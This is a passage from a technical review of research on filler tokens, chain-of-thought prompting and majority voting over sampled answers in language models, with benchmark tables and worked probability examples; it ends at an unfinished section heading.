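Filler positions could help a model find the greatest common divisor of 352 and 128, an example from the Redwood post. Euclid's method, the usual approach, divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders, here 96, 32 and 0, which gives the answer 32. Each division depends on the remainder from the one before. A model could instead test a different candidate divisor at each filler position, all at the same time, and a later layer could pick the largest that divides both numbers. This takes far more computation in total but only a few sequential steps.

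Brauer and colleagues looked for such work inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", they used the internal vector at each layer and filler position to score the vocabulary, as if the vector had come from the last layer. The first fact appeared at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum also appeared, in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

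The model may not use a number just because it can be read from its internal state, so the researchers also tested whether these numbers affect the answer. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and copied the stored internal results at the filler positions from one question into the run on the other. In the model's ranking of possible answers, the answer to the question they copied from rose from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carry information that affects the answer, although most of the copying didn't replace one answer with the other.

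Other gains don't fit this explanation. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples, and counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, those positions could no longer contain any work on the question, yet accuracy was still 60.7%. The gain here must come from something else, such as the way the extra tokens redistribute attention. So a small gain from filler is not enough to show that a model is doing hidden work on the problem.

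Repeating the problem in the prompt has been studied less closely. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that a model can only attend backwards, so when it reads the beginning of a problem it doesn't yet know how the problem ends. In the second copy, it can process the beginning after reading the whole problem. This would explain why two copies give most of the benefit, and why repeats help some models that filler doesn't help.

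### More width, the same depth

These gains are compatible with the ceiling theorems since, as He and colleagues point out, filler adds width and not depth.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler and a chain of thought produce different patterns inside DeepSeek V3. They used small systems of equations. For example, the model starts from ab = 51, computes da = 2ab − 21 and then answers 3da − 79, which takes four steps, giving 102, 81, 243 and 164. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the dots, so the run looked like an ordinary single pass with more positions to work in. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

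Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations from 31% to 61%, even though they have to be solved in order. Four steps fit comfortably in its roughly 60 layers, so the model scored low without filler because it used its depth poorly. Filler can raise accuracy only as far as the model's depth allows, but for problems this short that limit could be close to 100%.

It is less clear how extra width helps with a calculation that has to happen in sequence. One guess in the Redwood post, offered to show how odd a general benefit would be, is that a model's arithmetic may be noisy and that more positions let it do the same addition several times and average out the errors. In the expression quoted earlier, five of the six operations have to happen one after another, and only 77 − −56 can run alongside the rest. If filler helps there, it probably makes each step more reliable instead of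 shortening the sequence.

### Recalling two or three facts in a row

Both of Greenblatt's mathematical sets involve a lot of arithmetic, so the gains may come from arithmetic alone. Questions that chain facts together are a better test. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a two-hop question because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can identify element 86, radon. Researchers call this latent reasoning when the model doesn't write down the intermediate step.

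Models can easily answer such questions correctly for the wrong reason. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together could answer correctly without recalling 1984. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

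Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, which ruled out shortcuts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the first, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one. This shows that models can do two-hop recall in a single pass. It also suggests that facts learned in a short round of extra training are harder to combine than facts learned in the original training.

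Greenblatt therefore went back to natural facts and tried to remove the shortcuts. The first part of each question yields a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. Later parts use that number to identify an element, an American state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in a given year. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

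| Model | Two hops | Two hops, count to 300 | Three hops | Three hops, count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, even with the most helpful prompt. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Filler raises accuracy much more here than on competition problems, and the difficulty is mostly in recall, so filler is useful for more than arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues also found gains on a task with no numbers in its facts, such as naming the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, where DeepSeek V3 went from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%.

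The Gemini scores are again uncertain. The unusual way of suppressing reasoning may have lowered them, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would have raised them. Opus 4's scores don't have this problem.

Greenblatt's other tests show that these questions are hard because their steps must be done in order. When the task was to add two recalled facts, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% with five repeats and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler. The model can look up both facts at the same time, and only the addition has to wait. When the question also asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that depends on the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger drop than the second fact had caused.

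Recalling facts also takes up part of the pass. Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match text at each hop. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. None of the models could answer four-hop questions from memory.

### Models built to answer in one pass

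Some developers now sell direct answering as a product. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. A program sends Jev unstructured information and a set of possible answers, such as the departments that could receive a customer's complaint, and Jev returns a choice with a probability instead of writing text. It produces all its outputs in parallel, in a single query. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and says that Jev matches existing language models on this kind of quick decision.

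He and colleagues describe Jev as a one-pass transformer, so the ceiling theorems limit it no matter how it is trained. They still expect one pass to be enough for the tasks TypeSafe has in mind, such as classification, routing and extracting facts from a document. On these tasks, a chain of thought would use more compute without improving accuracy.

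## Where does chain-of-thought prompting help, and where is it overhead?

Chain-of-thought prompting can turn a model that usually gets multi-step arithmetic wrong into one that usually gets it right. On questions that mostly test knowledge or common sense, it raises accuracy by a few percentage points or not at all, and on a few kinds of task it lowers accuracy. The model writes extra tokens for the reasoning even when accuracy doesn't improve.

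### The two original prompts

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on maths problems by putting hand-written worked examples before each question. They compared this with an ordinary few-shot prompt, whose examples gave only the answers. On GSM8K, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model got 17.9% with the ordinary prompt and 56.9% with eight worked examples. On single-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative.

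The exact wording of the examples mattered little. Two other team members wrote their own chains of thought for the same questions, one person wrote a terser set, and the team also tried examples from GSM8K's training data. All of these beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

Kojima and colleagues used no examples and ran the model twice. The first prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second prompt contained the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored as follows on GSM8K.

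| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with chains of thought | 48.7% |
| Both | 51.5% |

Eight solved examples without reasoning added 5 points, while a single sentence added 30. Examples with worked reasoning did better still, but Kojima and colleagues found that performance dropped when the examples came from a different type of question.

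The same sentence didn't help with commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the chain of thought scored 54.8%. The direct answer scored 54.3% or 12.7% depending on the phrase used to extract it, so the measured gain was either half a point or 42 points. The 12.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong format, since guessing would get about half the questions right.

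These scores are now outdated, as an open model with 7 billion parameters gets 91% on GSM8K with a chain of thought. The method now also helps smaller models, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it helped only those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains.

### What do the written steps contribute?

A chain of thought changes several things at once, and any of them might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested three explanations other than the reasoning itself on two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM.

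| Change to the prompt | Explanation it tests | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes only an equation, then the answer | The chain helps because it produces the equation | Little gain |
| The model writes dots, as many as the equation has characters, then the answer | The chain helps because it gives the model more tokens to compute with | About the same as the ordinary prompt |
| The model gives the answer first, then the reasoning | The chain helps because it brings relevant knowledge to mind | About the same as the ordinary prompt |

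The clearest test puts the answer before the reasoning in the prompt's examples. The model still sees all the reasoning text, but the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting disappears, so the model needs to write the steps before it commits to an answer. Writing dots in place of reasoning didn't help the models of 2022 either, though some newer models do gain a little from filler.

The equation test is harder to interpret. Writing an equation before the answer helped on problems with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off the question. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too complicated to turn into an equation without first working through them in words. But the model also had to evaluate the equation immediately after writing it, and that could have been the difficult part.

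Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, separated planning from execution. They asked models to write a short Python program as a plan for solving a GSM8K problem. Then either the model gave the answer directly from the program, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and a theorem prover replaced the interpreter.

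Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many datasets. Models had to write out the calculation to score well, and using an interpreter or prover to carry out the plan worked better still in most settings. For these models, then, a chain of thought mostly helps with carrying out the steps, which ordinary software does more reliably. This applies only to problems that translate cleanly into code or logic.

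Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer on GSM8K. They found that 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by luck. They also read 50 that ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of those, the reasoning was nearly right but contained a slip such as a calculation error, a misplaced number or one missing step. The other 54% had serious problems with understanding the question or with coherence. A calculator would fix some of the slips but wouldn't help a model that has misread the question. Scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the missing steps and misreadings.

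### Three models on five benchmarks

Kurtulush measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on three newer open models, using the first 800 test questions from each benchmark, or all 164 for HumanEval. The study kept direct answers short by limiting them to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, compared with 2,048 for a chain of thought. The fifth benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice school science questions that two simple programs both got wrong in 2018.

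Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with direct answers, the percentage accuracy with a chain of thought, and the gain in percentage points. Because of rounding, some gains are off by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores shown.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
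| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

The gains on GSM8K and MATH are very large, and chance can't explain them. Of the six gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, only Qwen-2.5-7B's 4.6-point gain on MMLU was statistically significant by the study's test.

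Kurtulush preregistered a prediction that written reasoning would leave accuracy on the two multiple-choice benchmarks unchanged or lower it. An early draft reported a drop, which came from a scoring error. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the reply as the answer, and a chain of thought that goes through the options in order starts with A. The drop disappeared once the program looked for the final answer.

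The HumanEval results are the hardest to interpret. Direct answers could run to 256 tokens there, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining first. Kurtulush notes that the loss occurred in the smallest model but doesn't explain it. Strangely, that model also had the best direct score, 12 points above a model more than four times its size. HumanEval scoring had already needed one correction because end-of-message markers left in the code stopped it from running, so some of these differences may still come from formatting.

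Models may also have seen the multiple-choice questions in training. In 2018, no system scored significantly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on ARC-Challenge, while these models score 82% to 95% without any reasoning. The models have improved, but the questions are also widely available online. Scores that high leave little room for a chain of thought to help. Kurtulush therefore doesn't claim that the small gains prove the questions need only shallow computation.

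The maths results held up better under a similar check. GSM-Symbolic is a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't help. The gains were 65.4, 65.4 and 59.8 points, close to the originals. But Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so that model may have memorised some of the original answers.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

Benchmarks differ in subject, answer format and other ways besides the number of steps, so Kurtulush also grouped the questions within a benchmark by their number of steps. The step count was the number of calculations in the reference solution for GSM8K and a rougher count of equations for MATH. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-32B.

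| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Direct answers become less accurate as problems require more steps, whereas accuracy with a chain of thought falls by only about five points between the fewest steps and the most. On GSM8K, the model answers directly equally well with one step and with two or three, but its accuracy then falls by two thirds, from 53.8% to 18.0%, at four to six steps. Those last two groups contain 444 and 294 problems, so this drop is much more reliable than the result in the last GSM8K row, where the model got one of only 14 problems right directly.

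The chains were also longer on problems with more steps, averaging 558 tokens across the three models on one-step MATH problems and 839 on those with seven or more. Kurtulush points out that the experiment can't separate the intermediate results a chain provides from the extra computation, because a model can only compute more steps in sequence by writing more tokens.

Kurtulush published a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but it is safer to ignore because its direct scores average about 16%, the figure before the scoring correction, instead of the corrected 62.2%.

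The theory of serial depth predicts the pattern in the table, but the labels that Kurtulush used to sort whole benchmarks by depth are weak. As a check, another language model classified the kind of computation in about 200 questions from each benchmark. Its classifications matched Kurtulush's label for 96% of GSM8K questions and 87% of MATH questions, but for only 59% of MMLU, 4% of HumanEval and 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. The step counts for GSM8K don't depend on those labels.

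### The wider literature

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Several of those that did benefit turned out to involve counting or deduction.

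They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting gained up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made almost no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. There was no overall gain on MuSiQue, even though its questions require combining several facts.

Chain-of-thought prompting did raise scores on MMLU, so Sprague and colleagues looked at where the gain came from. They split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and those with one accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and since it may appear only in the response, you can't always use it to decide in advance whether to ask for reasoning. Still, the split explains how a benchmark of mostly factual questions can show a small average gain when hardly any of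 the factual questions benefit.

Chain-of-thought prompting sometimes helps with knowledge questions. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested nine reasoning prompts and a plain one on common-sense, science and medical questions, using six models from 2023 and earlier. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the plain prompt averaged 0.49 across the models and the reasoning prompts averaged between 0.47 and 0.54, so the choice of prompt hardly mattered on average. GPT-4 improved from 0.71 to 0.83 with the best prompt, but there were only 198 questions, and picking the best of nine prompts after seeing the results inflates the gain.

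The average gain of 12 points for mathematics in the literature is far smaller than the 54 to 68 that Kurtulush found. The pooled papers cover many tasks and models, but some of the gap may come from models that reasoned in their answers when asked to answer directly. Ariel and colleagues measured the gain against direct answers they had only requested and against direct answers they had forced in the way described earlier. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought on MATH-500 over the requested answers and 16.0 over the forced ones. It had replied at length to 79% of the requests for only an answer, so the requested answers already included most of the gain.

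The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. Among the 29 open models in the study, switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. The baseline also affects the old claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues checked this claim in eight model families that come in several sizes. On MATH-500, it held for seven families with requested answers but only four with forced ones.

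Asking Qwen4-Max for reasoning gains only 2.7 points over just asking for the answer, because the model already reasons most of the time. The 16.0 figure is closer to the effect of written reasoning itself, although starting a reply and cutting it short can disturb some models in other ways.

### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thinking into words. In a classic experiment, participants who described a face were then less able to recognise it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave language models larger versions of six such tasks from psychology.

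In one task, a model saw 15 letter strings that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Each invalid string differed from a valid one by a single letter. Guessing would get half of the 4,400 problems right.

| Model | Direct | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
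| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On a tenth of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this comparison is between two different models.

In the face task, a model had to pick out the same person from pictures of faces that all matched one description, down to eye colour and hair type. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in all six models that could process images. In a third task, models learned labels for items that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. With a chain of thought, they needed up to 331% more passes through the items to get all the labels right. *Look Light, Think Heavy*, a later study of models that process images (2026), also found that chain-of-thought prompting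 added little or did harm on mainly visual tasks.

Liu and colleagues suggest that words capture fine visual detail and complicated statistical patterns poorly, and that explaining things draws attention to simple rules, which is unhelpful when there are exceptions. They expected models to share these weaknesses because models also work in language, but they didn't expect models to share human weaknesses that have other causes. For example, people comparing several options on many features can't hold them all in memory, but a model has the whole list in its prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting helped on that task. It also generally helped models spot logical contradictions, a task in which most of the human participants had no training in logic. It made little difference on a task about tilting glasses of water.

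The comparison with people helps find risky tasks, but it doesn't show what goes wrong inside a model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested possible causes on similar problems. Each model was given several input-output pairs that followed a rule, such as a change to a grid or a translation into an invented language, and had to apply the rule to a new input. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by 5.1 points on average, and the gap widened with more examples.

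One possible cause is distance, since the reasoning separates the examples from the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recited text got longer. When they placed the model's own reasoning before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. On two datasets, the unrelated text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so distance can't be the only cause.

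The other cause is that models often failed to work out the rule from the examples, though they applied it fairly well when it was given to them. On one dataset, they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with a chain of thought. So they often wrote down a wrong rule and still gave the right answer, which suggests that the examples were guiding the answer directly. Written reasoning then adds a wrong explanation to a process that worked better without it.

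The reasoning models used about 40 times as many tokens as the standard models and at best matched the standard models' direct answers. All the models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the losses may differ for current models.

### Shorter chains

Even where reasoning helps, much of it may be unnecessary. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a limit to the usual prompt, as in "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens". In their example, GPT-4o-mini had to add up the hours someone spends on activities after work. When it answered directly, it got the total wrong. With the usual prompt, it got the total right in 258 tokens. With the 50-token limit, it was still right and used 86 tokens.

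Models don't keep to such limits exactly, and a limit that is too tight works less well than a moderate one. With a limit of 10 tokens, the model used 157 on the same problem. Han and colleagues interpret this as the model returning to its usual style when it can't follow the instruction.

The best token limit depends on the question, so the model estimated it first. One prompt asked for the minimum number of tokens a complete answer would need, and a second prompt set that number as the limit. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and average output length on six sets of maths problems.

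| Problems | Direct | Ordinary chain | Chain with estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.3%, 12 tokens | 81.4%, 318 tokens | 84.5%, 77 tokens |
| GSM8K-Zero | 97.2%, 19 tokens | 99.5%, 253 tokens | 98.7%, 23 tokens |
| MathBench, arithmetic | 59.7%, 41 tokens | 75.0%, 314 tokens | 73.7%, 40 tokens |
| MathBench, middle school | 33.3%, 5 tokens | 84.7%, 554 tokens | 79.3%, 238 tokens |
| MathBench, high school | 51.3%, 5 tokens | 84.0%, 653 tokens | 80.0%, 255 tokens |
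| MathBench, college | 44.0%, 5 tokens | 78.0%, 676 tokens | 70.0%, 260 tokens |

On average, the limit cut the output by about two thirds and accuracy by 2.7 points. Accuracy fell most on the college problems and did not fall on GSM8K. Questions in GSM8K-Zero already contain their answers, so the 253 tokens of the ordinary chain are almost all overhead. On that set, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a chain of thought (65.0%) than without one (70.3%).

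The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other ways to shorten the chain, including adding "Be concise", setting a word limit, and allowing at most five words per step (Chain of Draft). The instruction seems to matter less than the length it produces. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared many such prompts, including ones that asked for bullet points, only numbers, Chinese, or no spaces, and nearly all fell on one curve of accuracy against length. The curve applies only to chains that contain real information, and on MATH-500 more of the prompts fell below it. The study also found that each problem has a minimum number of tokens below which the model usually fails, which fits the drop in accuracy on the college problems.

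Training can shorten a model's reasoning with less loss of accuracy than prompting can. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model based on Qwen3.5-9B that uses 0.66 times as many tokens, with accuracy within one point of the original on 8,983 problems. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points, forced an answer each time, and found that 86% of the tokens saved came after the answer had stopped changing. However, the new model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than Qwen3.5-9B when both could use up to 80,000 tokens.

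*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) suggests that models can reach correct answers with far less text than a chain of thought uses. The researchers inserted internal vectors from a model's chain of thought into a direct-answer prompt and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. From these they built a direction for each question, then turned the direct prompt's last vector towards it once, before the model began to write. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought, which used ten times as many tokens. The method can't be used in practice because building the direction requires knowing the correct answer to the question, and the direction may carry part of that answer.

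## What does voting over many answers add?

Nearly half of the wrong chains of thought that Wei and colleagues read contained only a minor mistake, which a second attempt at the same problem might not repeat. Self-consistency relies on this, because the other chains can outvote a wrong one.

### Sampling, extracting and counting

A short program then extracts the final answer from each sampled chain and counts the answers, without using the reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues used examples that ended with "The answer is X", so for arithmetic their program only had to take the first number after "The answer is".

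The count estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. The probability of an answer a is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it:

P(a | question) = Σ_r P(r, a | question)

where r runs over every possible chain. Nobody can list all the chains, but the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of the sum. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, which can be a poor guide. Suppose the model's most likely chain has a probability of 10% and ends in a wrong answer, while thirty other chains, at 2% each, all end in the right one. Greedy decoding may well follow the wrong chain, even though the model would give the right answer 60% of the time.

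In one of the paper's examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40. One sampled chain worked out 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

### The gains in 2022

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared a single greedy chain with a vote over 40 sampled chains. The table shows the results for PaLM.

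| Benchmark | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | +17.9 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% | +12.5 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 79.0% | 86.6% | +7.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.3% | 81.6% | +6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.7% | +3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | +1.7 |

Voting helps most in mathematics and much less on commonsense questions. The gain also depends on how often the model is right with a single chain. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 4.1% on GSM8K with one chain and 7.3% with 40. Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten samples.

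Written reasoning can lower accuracy, and voting also made up for some of that loss. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over many chains. The direct answers had no vote, though, so part of the final gain may come from the extra samples.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned a higher probability. The simplest version, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a chain and so favours short chains, scored only 59.9% on GSM8K. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1%, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain count. The corrected probabilities were all very similar, so they hardly distinguished good chains from bad ones. The share of chains that agreed with the winning answer was more informative because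 it rose and fell with accuracy, so a narrow win is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6, the samples are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer. Five votes give the right result when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

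If the right answer has a probability of only 0.4, the same arithmetic works against it.

| Samples | Right answer at 60%, one rival | Right answer at 40%, one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The correct answer can win a vote even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 111 with probability 40%, 1 with 25%, 2 with 20% and 702 with 15%. If 111 is correct, it wins a vote over five samples about 50% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the wrong answers never repeated, two votes would be enough, and 111 would win at least 66% of the time. Both figures approach 100% as the number of samples grows.

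So a single sample's accuracy isn't enough to predict whether voting will help, because the right answer has to be more common than the most common wrong one. This may partly explain why voting gained so much on GSM8K, where a mistake can lead to almost any number, and less on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where there are only a few wrong answers to choose from.

### Why the gains flatten

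Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, model this by giving each question i its own probability p_i that a sample is right. The chance that a vote over n samples is right is then

Σ_{k=⌈n/2⌉..n} C(n, k) p_i^k (1 − p_i)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. As n grows, this approaches 1 for questions with p_i above 0.5 and 0 for those below. The accuracy on the whole benchmark is the average over all questions, so it levels off at the share of questions with p_i above 0.5.

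Suppose a made-up benchmark has three groups of questions, and the chance p that one sample is correct is 0.9 for half of the questions, 0.6 for 30% and 0.3 for 20%. Accuracy is 69% with one sample, 73% with a vote over five, 75% with 21 and 79% with 101, and it can't exceed 80% with any number of samples. A few votes get nearly all of the easy half right, so almost all later gains come from the middle group, which needs many votes.

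Accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. If a single sample has a 90% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, one sample gives 67.5% accuracy overall, a vote over five gives 70%, and a vote over 101 gives only 58%. This happens because voting quickly raises accuracy on the easy questions and slowly lowers it on the hard ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that found this pattern with real models.

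The formula requires the right answer to win at least half of the votes, so it underestimates the accuracy of voting when the wrong answers differ from one another. Wang, Jain and colleagues also describe a version with several possible answers, which behaves in much the same way. They selected question-answering problems where the right answer was not the most common one, and accuracy on them fell as the number of samples rose. Because they chose the problems for that property, the result illustrates the mathematical model more than it tests it, and it doesn't show how common such problems are.

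### When the samples share a mistake

The jury theorem that people often cite in support of voting assumes that the voters' errors are independent. Samples from one model come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they tend to fail on the same questions. A common way to express this is the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two samples. With ρ = 0.3, eight samples count as about 2.6. With ρ = 0.1, even a thousand count as only about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

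This fits the binomial model, because two samples can be independent once the question is fixed and still be correlated across a benchmark, where a hard question is hard for both. The formula measures how much the vote share varies, not how accurate the vote is. *Odds Law* includes a proof that if the right answer has more than half of the probability on every question, voting still converges on it, only more slowly. Voting hurts accuracy on questions where the model favours a wrong answer.

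Errors in repeated answers from the same model can be very highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two draws from the same model on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 draws equivalent to about 1.1 independent draws. That study averaged the estimates instead of voting on them. Errors from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

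Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often voting replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They tested two models with a billion parameters or fewer, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting over five samples was 1.5 to 7 points more accurate than the greedy answer in seven of the eight settings and 3 points less accurate in the eighth.

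These small net changes are the difference between larger gains and losses. For the uncompressed Qwen model on GSM8K, voting corrected 12% of the answers and spoiled 10.5%. Across the settings, 80% to 90% of the spoiled answers were replaced by one with no more than two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of these cases, the right answer was among the five samples but lost the vote. The 3-point loss comes from 14 spoiled answers and 8 corrected ones, so it could easily be chance. The study doesn't cover larger models or more than five samples.

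### Choosing better than the majority

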